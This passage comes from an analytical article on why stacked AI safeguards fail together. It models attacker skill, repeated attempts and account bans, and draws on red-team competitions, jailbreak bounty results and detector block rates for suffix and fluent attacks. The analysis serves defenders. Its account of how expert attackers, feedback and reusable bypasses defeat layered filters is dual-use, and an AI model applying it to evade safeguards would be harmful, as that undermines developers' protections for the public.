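The agreement isn't always so close. Mori and colleagues compare several models with the same average default rate, 1.65%, and the same correlation, 0.0655. One is the beta model, and another has two kinds of outcome, with default rates near 0 and near 1. If a default is treated as a bypassed safeguard, both models give the same joint rate for two layers. But their formulas imply that, among attackers who have passed two layers, the bypass rate for a third is about 14% in the beta model and 81% in the other. A developer who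 has measured only pairs of safeguards therefore can't work out the joint rate for a longer stack without assuming something about how skill is distributed.

Credit analysts worry less about the choice of distribution. Doria and colleagues cite a standard reference for the claim that, once the average and the correlation are fixed, the distribution's shape seems to matter only for the most extreme 1% of outcomes. That is less reassuring for safeguards, because every layer failing at once is that kind of extreme outcome.

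### The effective number of layers

The understatement factor measures an error in a prediction. A developer may prefer to know how many layers' worth of protection a stack provides, and Yang proposes a measure of this. The effective number of layers is the number of independent safeguards, all of the same typical strength, that would give the observed joint bypass rate. As a formula,

effective number of layers = ln(joint bypass rate) / ln(g),

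where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' average bypass rates. For two layers, g is the square root of the product of the two rates. Ecologists use a similar construction, as Yang points out, when they express a community's diversity as the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse.

If the layers' bypasses are independent, the effective number of layers equals the actual number. In the running example, g is 4.9%, and the effective number is 1.33 for two layers, 1.50 for three and 1.67 for four. Each layer after the second adds only about 0.17, so it would take six layers to reach the 0.24% joint rate that the product rule predicts for two.

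The effective number is smallest under perfect coupling, when every attempt that passes the strongest layer also passes all the others. The joint rate then equals the strongest layer's average rate, and the effective number is ln(smallest average rate) / ln(g), which Yang calls the floor. The floor is 1 when the layers are equally strong, as in the running example, and higher when they are not. If one layer lets through 1% of attempts and another 25%, their geometric mean is 5% and the floor is 1.54. The pair would score 1.54 even if the weaker layer stopped nothing that the stronger one had missed. Yang therefore reports the floor beside each effective number and calculates how far the number lies between the floor and the actual count of layers.

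The running example's effective number of 1.33 happens to fall within the 1.2 to 1.4 range that Yang measured for pairs of AI judges, though Yang compared different actions, not different attackers. An effective number also doesn't show which stack protects more. Two independent safeguards that each let through 60% of attempts have an effective number of 2.0, the maximum for a pair, yet 36% of attempts get past both. The pair in the running example scores 1.33 and lets through under 2%.

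### What another layer still adds

Layering safeguards is still useful. In the running example, the second safeguard cuts the bypass rate from 4.9% to 1.84%. Of the 4,900 people who got past the first, it stops 1,862 of the 1,900 novices and 1,200 of the 3,000 experts, or 3,062 in total. A third safeguard stops another 757 people, and a fourth another 433.

The product rule overstates what each added safeguard contributes. The second safeguard stops 62% of the attackers who reach it, and the third and fourth stop about 40% each, while the product rule predicts about 95% for each. A developer deciding whether another safeguard is worth its drawbacks, including the legitimate requests it will block, should use the lower figures.

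Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer but does not eliminate it, because the joint bypass rate falls whenever the second layer blocks anything the first lets through. Littlewood and colleagues similarly conclude that using diverse versions of software can be expected to improve reliability over a single version, though researchers disagree about how much.

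The gain from adding a second safeguard is sometimes too small to detect. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards, with both members of each pair running together, and no pair let through fewer attacks than its stronger member did alone. Most of those safeguards had little effect on the attacks by themselves, so a second one added little. A stack of six did somewhat better. Attacks on it succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 65% for the best single safeguard in the stack.

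## What changes when attackers try more than once

When attackers can try more than once, the share of attempts that succeed no longer equals the share of attackers who succeed. The product rule can then give too low an estimate for attempts and too high an estimate for attackers.

Suppose each of the 100,000 attackers in the running example makes 100 attempts. Of the 10 million attempts, 183,800 get past both safeguards. The success rate is still 1.838%, which the product rule understates by a factor of 7.7. But the 5,000 experts account for 180,000 of these successes, an average of 36 each. Only 8,726 attackers succeed at least once, compared with the 21,368 that the product rule predicts.

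### The share of attackers who ever succeed

Let q be an attacker's joint bypass rate on a single attempt, and let n now stand for the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. So

share of attackers who succeed within n attempts = average of 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ over all attackers.

With skill tiers, each tier counts in proportion to its size. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for repeated attacks on AI models, but averages over harmful requests of varying difficulty instead of attackers of varying skill.

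In the running example, experts have a joint bypass rate of 36% and novices have one of 0.04%. Within ten attempts, 98.8% of experts (4,942 people) and 0.4% of novices (379 people) succeed, which is 5.3% of all attackers. An analyst using the product rule would give every attacker a 0.24% chance on each attempt and predict that 2.4% succeed within ten.

The last column of this table shows what happens if the analyst has measured the true joint rate of 1.838% but still treats all attackers as alike.

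| Attempts per attacker | True share of attackers who succeed | Estimate from the product rule | Estimate from the true joint rate, attackers assumed alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84% | 0.24% | 1.84% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 2.4% | 16.9% |
| 26 | 6.0% | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| 100 | 8.7% | 21.4% | 84.4% |
| 1,000 | 36.3% | 91.0% | almost 100% |

### Why the product rule becomes too high

The product rule starts to overstate the share of attackers who have succeeded at the 26th attempt. Nearly every expert has succeeded by the tenth attempt, so almost all later successes come from novices, who add only about 38 people per attempt. Under the product rule, everyone who has not yet succeeded keeps the same 0.24% chance, so the rule adds about 240 people on the first attempt and still adds 226 on the 26th.

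The number 26 is specific to this example, but if experts are better than novices at both safeguards, the product rule always gives too high an estimate after enough independent attempts. The people still trying by then are novices, whose true chance of beating both safeguards in one attempt is lower than the product of the average rates.

The product rule makes two errors with opposite effects. It sets the average chance of success per attempt too low, which lowers the estimated share of attackers who get through. It also assumes that every attacker has the same chance, which raises the estimate when attackers make more than one attempt. Correcting only the average makes the estimate for 100 attempts much worse, at 84.4% when the true share is 8.7%. An analyst who measures the joint bypass rate directly therefore still needs to know how it varies between attackers.

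Schaeffer and colleagues found the same slowdown in data on repeated attacks. For any single harmful request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over many requests usually shrinks much more slowly, because some requests succeed so rarely that they take a very large number of attempts. The overall failure rate fell much faster for one model, which eventually answered every request attackers put to it.

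Skill that varies smoothly gives a similar result. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a formula for success rates that follow a beta distribution, again across requests. If α and β are the two parameters of the distribution, the share still without a success after many attempts is approximately

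[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × n^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. We can apply this to attackers by choosing a beta distribution whose joint bypass rates have the same average and variance as in the running example. Then α is about 0.036, and each tenfold increase in attempts removes only about 8% of the attackers who have not yet succeeded. The share who have succeeded is 7.1% after ten attempts and 14% after 100. The product rule now becomes too high after about 55 attempts instead of 26.

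A ranking based on single attempts can also reverse. Feng and colleagues found that one attack method did worse than another with one try per request, but had overtaken it by 15 tries. The same could happen with safeguards. A stack that gave every attacker a joint bypass rate of 1% would let fewer attackers through on the first attempt than the stack in the running example. But after 100 attempts each, 63% of attackers would have beaten it, compared with 8.7% for the running example.

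### Persistence, bans and practice

These calculations assume that every attacker makes the same number of attempts, which is unlikely. Skilled attackers might make more attempts because they expect to succeed, or fewer because they succeed early.

If experts make 100 attempts each and novices make one, about 5.0% of attackers and 30% of attempts succeed. If novices make 100 attempts each and experts make one, about 5.5% of attackers succeed but only 0.06% of attempts do. With identical safeguards, the share of attackers who succeed barely changes, but the share of attempts that succeed differs by a factor of about 500.

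The share of attempts that succeed also depends heavily on whether attackers stop after a success. If everyone in the example stops at their first success or their 100th attempt, whichever comes first, 8.7% of attackers still succeed. But the share of attempts that succeed falls to 0.09%, because experts soon succeed and stop, while novices make nearly all the attempts. A developer who saw only the 0.09% could easily overestimate the safeguards.

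Developers can also limit attempts by banning accounts. If the developer in the example bans each attacker after three failures, 3,689 experts and 114 novices succeed. Compared with allowing 100 attempts, the ban prevents 97% of the novices' successes but only 26% of the experts'. The ban prevents fewer successes if people can return under new accounts, and one person will then appear as several in the developer's records.

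One person's attempts may not be independent either. Suppose 36% of experts have a method that always works and the other 64% have none. An expert's average chance on each attempt is still 36%, but anyone who fails the first time will always fail, so the number of successful experts stays at 1,800 however many times they try. Practice, by contrast, makes repeated attempts more effective, because someone who learns from failures has a better chance on later attempts.

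Feedback on which safeguard blocked an attempt weakens layering, because it lets an attacker make progress against each safeguard separately. If attackers keep that progress between attempts, a novice has a 75% chance of getting past both safeguards within 100 attempts, compared with 3.9% if one of those attempts has to beat both at once. Experts gain almost nothing, since nearly all of them succeed anyway.

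### Attempts and hours per success

In public competitions, the share of teams that succeed can be much higher than the share of submissions that succeed. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) asked teams to write emails that would trick an AI assistant into sending a message without permission. In the main phase, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions, and fewer than 1% of those submissions succeeded. But in one scenario, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat a text classifier, 32% beat an AI judge and 17% beat all the defences combined. The comparison is loose because the 1% figure pools many scenarios. Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer to compare defences by the share of teams that succeed, because the share of submissions that succeed depends partly on where teams choose to focus their effort.

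They also counted how many submissions each successful team made before its first success. The average was 89 against the text classifier, 159 against a detector that reads the model's internal activity, and 506 against the AI judge. These averages exclude teams that never succeeded, so a typical team probably needs more attempts. But the organisers told teams which parts of each submission had worked and did not penalise failures, which made success easier than it would be against many live systems.

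The counts also varied widely around their averages. If every team had the same fixed chance of success on each submission, the standard deviation of these counts would be about equal to the average. It was 426 for the text classifier, nearly five times the average, and 948 for the AI judge. Differences in skill would produce this pattern, but so would differences between scenarios and teams' habit of reusing a working attack from one scenario in the next.

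*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which persistence varied just as widely. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts, or roughly 4,800 each, while the others averaged about 80. The top 50 also accounted for about 88% of successes. If these were the same 50 people, they succeeded no more often per attempt than everyone else, which would count against the idea that persistence rises with skill. But they may have chosen harder targets.

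One participant in that competition produced 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. These count as 63 successful attempts but only one successful attacker. The formula for independent attempts does not describe this person well, because successes were much easier to get after the first one.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the AI developer Anthropic paid people to look for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system, or one per 53,000. They found two in 226,000 queries to a newer system and five in 569,000 queries to a cheaper version, or about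 one per 113,000 in both cases.

The two newer systems look equally strong by that measure, but less equal when compared by how long attacks took to find. The one method that got the first system to answer all eight questions took 100 hours to find, while vulnerabilities in the cheaper version took 33 hours on average. This is weak evidence of a difference, because the 100 hours come from a single discovery and the two figures measure different kinds of success. No paid participant found a method that got the cheaper version to answer all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts working outside the payment scheme did, with substantial effort, find methods that worked across the questions.

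That result is a reason to be cautious about tests in which nobody succeeds. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a protected model. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that reliably gets past the safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. If every hour of effort were equally likely to produce one, we could be 95% confident that the rate was below about one per 1,600 hours. But that limit applies to the average hour in this group, and an unusually skilled attacker could need far less time.

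The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs specialists to attack models. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), its team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models' safeguards against certain kinds of harmful request. The models were released six months apart.

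The benefit of a 40-fold increase depends on how many times experts try. In the running example, it would cut an expert's joint bypass rate from 36% to 0.9%. The share of experts who succeed within ten attempts would fall from 99% to 9%, but 60% would still succeed within 100 attempts.

### Matching the count to the harm

For some harms, an attacker only needs to find one reusable bypass. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because someone without scientific training would need reliable, detailed answers to most of the questions that arise in making a weapon. A reusable bypass would provide those answers in a way that a single lucky answer would not. A risk estimate for this kind of harm should define "success" in the formula as finding such a bypass, and count the attackers who ever do.

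Other harms grow with use, as when each fraudulent message that a model writes can cheat another victim. For these harms, the estimate should count every successful attempt, including repeated successes by the same person. The one-attempt understatement factor still applies if everyone makes the same number of attempts, but if experts make more attempts than novices, the average has to give experts more weight.

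If a successful attacker can share the bypass, what matters is the chance that anyone finds it. Suppose 100 people drawn at random from the example population make one attempt each. The chance that at least one succeeds is 84%, while the product rule gives 21%. If one person drawn at random makes all 100 attempts, the chance is only 8.7%, because that person is probably a novice, whereas a group of 100 almost certainly includes an expert.

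## What reliability theory adds, and when the correlation disappears or reverses

Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s. To protect critical systems such as flight controls from programming errors, they proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running every version on each input and usually taking the majority's output. They hoped the versions would fail independently. The theory that explains why this doesn't happen also shows when differences in attacker skill leave two safeguards' failures uncorrelated, or make the safeguards fail together less often than the product rule predicts.

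### Some inputs are hard for every team

The explanation comes from *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985). The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of programs that would fail on x if every programmer who could have written the program did so. Two teams that work separately are like two random draws from these programmers, so both versions fail on x with probability θ(x)², which means the failures are independent for that input.

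But nobody knows which input will come next. Averaging over the inputs X that the program receives in use gives

P(both versions fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X)).

The first term is the product rule. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally hard.

To apply the model to safeguards, replace the input with the attacker and difficulty with skill.

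| Software model | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| An input | An attacker |
| The mix of inputs in use | The attacker population |
| A separately written version | A safeguard |
| A version fails on the input | The attacker bypasses the safeguard |
| Difficulty: the chance that a version fails on this input | Skill: what sets this attacker's chance of a bypass |
| Variance of difficulty across inputs | Variance of bypass rates across attackers |

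The equation then becomes the earlier one for two equally strong layers. An input that defeats most programs corresponds to an expert attacker, and an input that every program handles corresponds to an attacker who never gets past any layer.

Hughes developed a similar model for hardware at about the same time, with operating environments in place of inputs. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) explains it with two similar pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one fails, the environment is probably stressful, so the other is more likely to fail too.

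The error can be very large even when failures are rare. In a worked example by Littlewood and colleagues, a program has five possible inputs. One occurs 99% of the time and never causes a failure. Each of the other four causes between 10% and 70% of versions to fail. An average version fails 0.58% of the time, so the product rule predicts that two versions will fail together 0.0034% of the time. The true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. Like the 900,000 hopeless attackers added to the running example earlier, the common, easy input lowers the average without making the hard cases any easier.

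Eckhardt and Lee found that mild differences in difficulty between inputs matter too. In one of their examples, almost 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and the hardest inputs cause only 10% of versions to fail. A single version fails on about one in 5,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail on less than one in a billion inputs. Under their model, a majority vote needs 17 versions to be that reliable.

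That example differs from a stack of safeguards because its versions vote. On an input that defeats more than half of all possible versions, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. A stack blocks a request if any layer blocks it, so adding a layer can't raise the joint bypass rate unless the new layer interferes with the existing ones.

The two settings also differ in their source of randomness. A finished program either fails on a given input or doesn't, and the probability θ(x) reflects uncertainty about which program a team will write. Eckhardt and Lee's result is therefore an average over all the pairs of programs that teams might have written. A particular pair might never fail together, because no input makes both fail. With safeguards, the randomness comes from the attempt, since the same attacker sometimes gets past a safeguard and sometimes doesn't. The covariance then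 describes the two safeguards a developer has, so the developer can't infer it from how pairs of safeguards usually behave.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption directly and published the full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. For the experiment, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

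Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another and answered their questions by email. They accepted each program only after it had passed 200 randomly generated tests. They used a different set of tests for each program, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

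Six of the 27 programs never failed, and all of them succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. Yet on some tests, eight programs failed at once. Even if every program had failed 1% of the time, which is more than any of them did, eight or more would fail on the same test only about once in five billion tests if failures were independent. Ganssle quotes the experimenters' conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

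The students' reports fit Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. When Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem had been hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers. These reports are weaker evidence than the failure counts, since people may find a task hard and still get it right. The experiment also covered only one task, and most of the students had little work experience. Some advocates of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it.

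Redundancy still helped on average in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Littlewood and colleagues report that combinations of three versions with a majority vote were on average ten times more reliable than single versions, although some combinations were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

### When two layers are hard for different people

Eckhardt and Lee assume that the same inputs are hard for both teams. As Littlewood and colleagues explain, Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in 1989. A project manager can require two teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures, and each method then has its own difficulty function. If θ_A(x) is the chance that a version written with method A fails on x, and θ_B(x) is the chance for method B, then

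P(both versions fail) = E[θ_A(X)] × E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X)).

This is the identity already derived for safeguards. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so the versions fail together less often than the product rule predicts if the inputs that are hard under method A are easy under method B. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, give the extreme case, where joint failure is impossible because, on every input, at least one of the two methods has no chance of producing a version that fails.

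With two skill tiers, it is easy to see when the covariance is zero. The formula for it was w(1 − w)(e₁ − n₁)(e₂ − n₂), where w is the experts' share and e and n are the bypass rates of experts and novices at each safeguard. It is zero in only two cases:

- Everyone is equally skilled, so w is 0 or 1 or the two groups have the same bypass rates.
- At least one of the two layers stops novices and experts equally often.

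Adding a layer that stops all attackers equally often doesn't remove the correlation between the other layers. If a developer adds one to the running example, the joint bypass rate of the first two safeguards is still 1.838%, and the bypass rate for all three is 1.838% multiplied by the new layer's bypass rate.

With more than two tiers, positive and negative contributions to the correlation can also cancel. Suppose a third of attackers are novices, a third are intermediate and a third are experts. These tiers pass one safeguard 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, and another 20%, 5% and 20% of the time. The average rates are 30% and 15%, and the rate of passing both (the joint rate) is 4.5%, exactly their product. This match is a coincidence of the mix. If the novices left, the joint rate would be 5.75% and the product 5.0%. If only the intermediate attackers left, both would be 6.0%, because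 the remaining tiers pass the second safeguard at the same rate.

The correlation reverses if experts do better than novices against one safeguard and worse against the other. In the running example, novices get past the first safeguard 2% of the time and experts 60%. The correlation would reverse if the second safeguard were one that novices get past 10% of the time and experts 2%. Such a safeguard might look for signs of elaborate prompt-writing that ordinary requests lack.

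The new safeguard's average bypass rate is 9.6%, so the product rule predicts a joint rate of 0.049 × 0.096, or 0.47%. Among the people who bypass the first safeguard, 190 of the 1,900 novices and 60 of the 3,000 experts also bypass the new one. That is 250 people out of 100,000, or 0.25%, about half the predicted rate.

The original second safeguard had an average bypass rate of 4.9%, so in separate tests it would look about twice as strong as the new one. Behind the first safeguard, though, it lets through 1,838 people, compared with 250 for the new one.

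This advantage may not last. An expert can usually do whatever a novice can, including sending a plain request, so an expert who knows how the whole stack works should do at least as well against it as a novice, even if the expert's usual approach does worse against one layer. In the example, experts get past both safeguards more often than novices, 1.2% of the time compared with 0.2%. If experts also learned to pass the second safeguard 10% of the time while still passing the first 60% of the time, the overall rate of getting past both would nearly double to 0.49%. The product rule would then be correct because the covariance would be zero.

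Evidence from software gives little reason to expect a negative correlation by default. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in data from another experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived. They doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They still expect different methods to have somewhat different difficulty functions, so that forcing teams to use different methods should help if it doesn't make the individual versions worse.

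Both software models also assume that the teams work in complete isolation, which makes their failures independent on any given input. Salako and Strigini drop this assumption. If both teams receive the same clarification of the specification, or test their programs on the same cases, their failures can be correlated even on a single input. The joint failure rate then includes a further covariance, like the one a shared flaw adds for attackers of equal skill.

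Sharing can still be worthwhile, because it may improve both versions enough to outweigh the added correlation. Suppose the developers of the two original safeguards in the running example exchange records of successful attacks. Experts now pass each safeguard 40% of the time instead of 60%. Because the safeguards have become more alike, experts pass both 25% of the time, rather than the 16% that independence would give. The number of experts who get through still falls from 1,800 to 1,250.

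### From accidental failures to deliberate attacks

Littlewood and Strigini applied these models to computer security in 2004. They had to answer the objection that probability doesn't apply to security. A software failure may be an accident, but an attacker acts on purpose, so it isn't obvious what is random.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that even deliberate attacks are uncertain for the defender, because the owner of a system doesn't know who will attack it, how, or when an attack will next succeed. They compare this to software failures, which have to be described with probabilities because a user can't predict when an input that triggers a fault will arrive. Some engineers had concluded that these failures were not random, since a faulty program fails every time it gets the same input under the same conditions. Littlewood and Strigini interpret the probability of a one-off event as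 a degree of belief.

This seems right, but it doesn't supply the numbers. They accept that vandalism by large crowds produces enough data for forecasts, while statistical extrapolation is close to impossible for a one-off attack by a hostile government. In the running example, the 5% share of experts could be measured for the vandals but would be mostly a judgement for the hostile government. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, similarly defend probability as a way to reason consistently about uncertainty, without claiming that it removes any.

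Deliberate intent does matter once intruders find a hole. They may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it, so later intrusions follow a different pattern from the first. Littlewood and Strigini therefore apply their argument mainly to new kinds of intrusion.

They distinguish three approaches to making layers fail differently, and the approaches have different best outcomes.

**Separation** keeps the layers away from shared causes of failure, for example by running them on different machines or having different teams build them. At best, the layers then fail independently, but even that is unlikely because they still face the same attacks. In the running example, the second safeguard is separate because it comes from another company, yet 1,838 attackers still get through.

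In **forced diversity**, designers make the layers work in different ways without knowing in detail which attacks each will stop. This makes a negative correlation possible but doesn't guarantee one.

In **tailored diversity**, the designer uses such knowledge to make each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. The safeguard that experts pass only 2% of the time is an example, because experts are the most likely to have passed the first safeguard.

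How much any of these helps depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini describe a service that runs on several servers. Each extra server adds as much work for an intruder as the first if each has a separate password to guess, but almost none if the same flaw opens them all. Gashi and colleagues similarly conclude that, in control systems with three redundant communication channels, giving each channel its own encryption key can make an attacker's task much harder but does not make up for a serious weakness in the encryption itself.

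Littlewood and Strigini also warn that attackers control the mix of attacks. An engineer can often treat the weather or network traffic as given, but attackers who learn that one approach works better than another can switch to it. A covariance measured on last year's attacks may then no longer apply.

### How the mix of attacks can reverse the correlation

Published block rates for two detectors show how much the covariance can depend on the mix. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested several detectors on 100 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, a small open model. One was a likelihood filter, which flags text to which the model assigns low probability. Another was a mid-layer probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. Alotaibi and Ahmed set both to block 1% of ordinary instructions.

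They tested three classes of attack. "Plain" attacks are the harmful requests unchanged. "Suffix" attacks add the same ready-made text to every request, and "fluent" attacks use a computer search to find a readable prompt tailored to each request. The table below shows bypass rates, calculated from their block rates.

| Attack class | Passes the likelihood filter | Passes the mid-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
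| Plain | 100% | 11% |
| Suffix | 0% | 78% |
| Fluent | 100% | 100% |

From these figures we can calculate what would happen if attackers used two of the classes equally often.

| Equal mix of | Average rate, filter | Average rate, probe | Joint rate by the product rule | Joint rate from the class rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix and fluent | 50% | 89% | 44.5% | 50% |
| Plain and fluent | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
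| Plain and suffix | 50% | 44.5% | 22.3% | 5.5% |

The covariance between the same two detectors can therefore be positive, zero or negative, depending on which attacks they face. In a mix of fluent and suffix attacks it is positive, because fluent attacks get past both detectors more often, so the product rule underestimates joint bypasses. In a mix of plain and fluent attacks it is zero, because the filter passes all of them, so the product rule is correct. In a mix of plain and suffix attacks it is negative, because plain attacks get past the filter more often but the probe much less often, and the product rule predicts four times too many joint bypasses.

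These joint rates are calculated from the separate block rates, and Alotaibi and Ahmed did not measure them for these mixes. The calculation assumes both detectors see the same prompts. It doesn't require independence within a class, because the filter lets through either all or none of each class.

The figures also cover only detection, and a prompt that passes both detectors may still fail to produce a harmful answer. With no safeguards added, Alotaibi and Ahmed counted 7% of plain attempts as successful, compared with 32% of suffix attempts and 74% of fluent ones. In the mix of plain and suffix attacks, the 5.5% of attempts that pass both detectors are all plain, so probably few of them would produce a harmful answer.

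Using these classes to represent skill is another simplification. Tailoring a prompt to each request presumably takes more skill or better tools than sending the request unchanged, but anyone can copy a ready-made suffix. The table shows that the sign of the covariance can change with the mix of attacks, but not how real novices and experts would compare.

The results also depend on the model behind the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the measurements on Llama-2-7b-chat, which is more strongly trained to refuse. The filter's rates were the same, but the probe let through only 6% of plain attacks, 7% of suffix attacks and 51% of fluent ones. For an equal mix of plain and suffix attacks, the joint rate is then 3.0% and the product 3.25%, so the reversal almost disappears. For suffix and fluent attacks, the joint rate is 25.5% and the product 14.5%, a larger relative error than on Vicuna.

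A developer would be taking a risk by relying on the negative covariance found on Vicuna, because every fluent attack in the table passes both detectors. If attackers switched to fluent attacks, the joint bypass rate would rise from 5.5% to 100%. A low joint rate is reassuring only if attackers have no attack that works well against the whole stack.

### Choosing the next layer

A safeguard's average bypass rate can be a poor guide to how many more attackers it will stop when added to existing safeguards. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the best pair of intrusion detectors isn't necessarily the two that perform best alone, because the pair's performance also depends on how often both miss the same attack.

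In the running example, 38 novices and 1,800 experts get past the first two safeguards. The table compares three options for a third safeguard, again assuming that bypasses are independent for attackers of the same skill.

| Third safeguard | Its average bypass rate | Novices who pass all three | Experts who pass all three | Joint bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38 | 1,800 | 1.838% |
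| Stops 99.9% of novices and no experts | 5.1% | 0 | 1,800 | 1.800% |
| Stops half of everybody | 50% | 19 | 900 | 0.919% |
| Stops half of experts and no novices | 97.5% | 38 | 900 | 0.938% |

Adding the safeguard that stops half of all attackers stops 919 more people, while adding the one that stops 99.9% of novices stops only 38 more. A developer who looked only at average bypass rates would choose the one that stops novices, because its average rate is about a tenth of the other's. Under the product rule, choosing it would mean that only about a tenth as many attackers get past all three layers.

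The safeguard that stops only experts blocks 900 attackers who would otherwise have succeeded, nearly as many as the safeguard that stops half of all attackers. Tested separately, it looks almost useless because it lets through 97.5% of all attackers.

The ranking would be different if there were no other safeguards. On its own, the safeguard that stops 99.9% of novices would let through 5,095 of the 100,000 attackers, while the one that stops half of all attackers would let through 50,000. The novice-stopping safeguard adds little here because the first two safeguards have already stopped nearly all the novices. To choose well, a developer has to test each candidate on the kinds of attackers who get past the existing safeguards, and in this example 98% of them are experts.

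## Evidence that attackers differ and that skill carries from one safeguard to another

The novices and experts in the running example are invented. Whether they resemble real attackers depends on how much real attackers differ in their chance of bypassing a safeguard, and on whether those who do well against one safeguard also do well against others. Security competitions provide evidence on both, because the organisers know which competitors beat which targets.

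### Eleven challenges and 217 competitors

HackerOne, which arranges rewards for people who find security flaws, and Hack The Box, which hosts hacking exercises, ran a ten-day competition in September 2025. Competitors attacked AI applications in 11 challenges. Nine required them to extract protected information, and two required them to make the application misjudge something. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 solved at least one challenge.

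From the easiest of the 11 challenges to the hardest, the number of competitors who solved each was 213, 182, 182, 182, 175, 169, 168, 153, 139, 133 and 74. Dividing each number by 217, the total number of competitors, and multiplying the results gives 2.7%, so the product rule predicts that about 6 competitors would solve all 11. In fact 72 did (33%), which is 12.5 times the prediction. The highest possible factor with these solve counts was 12.8, because only 74 people solved the hardest challenge.

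The effective number of layers, meaning the number of independent challenges of typical difficulty that would give the same result, is about 3.3. Its floor for these counts is 3.26. (All these figures are calculations from the published counts. The published percentages differ slightly, because some of them appear to divide by 216 active competitors instead of 217.)

We can also see the dependence without multiplying anything, by splitting competitors according to whether they solved the other ten challenges.

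| | Competitors | Opened the hardest challenge | Solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the other ten | 123 | 123 | 72 |
| Did not solve all of the other ten | 94 | 47 | 2 |
| All | 217 | 170 | 74 |

Of the competitors who solved the other ten, 59% also solved the hardest one, compared with 2% of the rest. The correlation (phi) between solving the other ten and solving the hardest one is 0.59.

The effect persists without the hardest challenge. The product rule predicts that 17 people would solve the other ten, but 123 did. Of the 133 people who solved the second-hardest challenge, 123 also solved all nine easier ones. The results come close to a pattern in which anyone who solves a given challenge also solves every easier one.

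The competitors also differed widely in how many challenges they solved. The 124 who solved at least ten averaged 10.6, while the other 93 averaged about five. If results on different challenges were independent, the number solved per competitor would have a standard deviation of about 1.4. The gap between these two groups alone implies a standard deviation of at least 2.8.

### Skill, effort or shared answers

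Differences in persistence could also produce this pattern. Some people lose interest after a few challenges and so fail all the later ones.

The published totals show that this happened often. The 217 competitors and 11 challenges make 2,387 combinations, of which 617 ended without a solution. But competitors launched challenges only 2,116 times, including repeats, so in at least 271 combinations the competitor never launched the challenge. If nobody can solve a challenge without launching it, the competitor never tried in at least 271 of the 617 failures, or about 44%.

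Bozdemir and colleagues report who opened the hardest challenge, so for that challenge we can exclude people who never opened it. Among the 170 who did, 59% of those who had solved the other ten challenges succeeded, compared with 4% (2 out of 47) of those who hadn't. Phi falls from 0.59 to 0.49, so the decision not to open the challenge explains some of the correlation but not most of it. Some of the 47 may still have given up after a brief look, while others worked on the challenge for days.

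Competitors may also have shared solutions. Bozdemir and colleagues sometimes call them players and sometimes teams, and a team pools its members' knowledge. A competitor with a well-informed friend would look like an expert in these data. Some familiar tactics also worked reliably against filters, so part of the apparent skill may be knowledge that a beginner could learn quickly.

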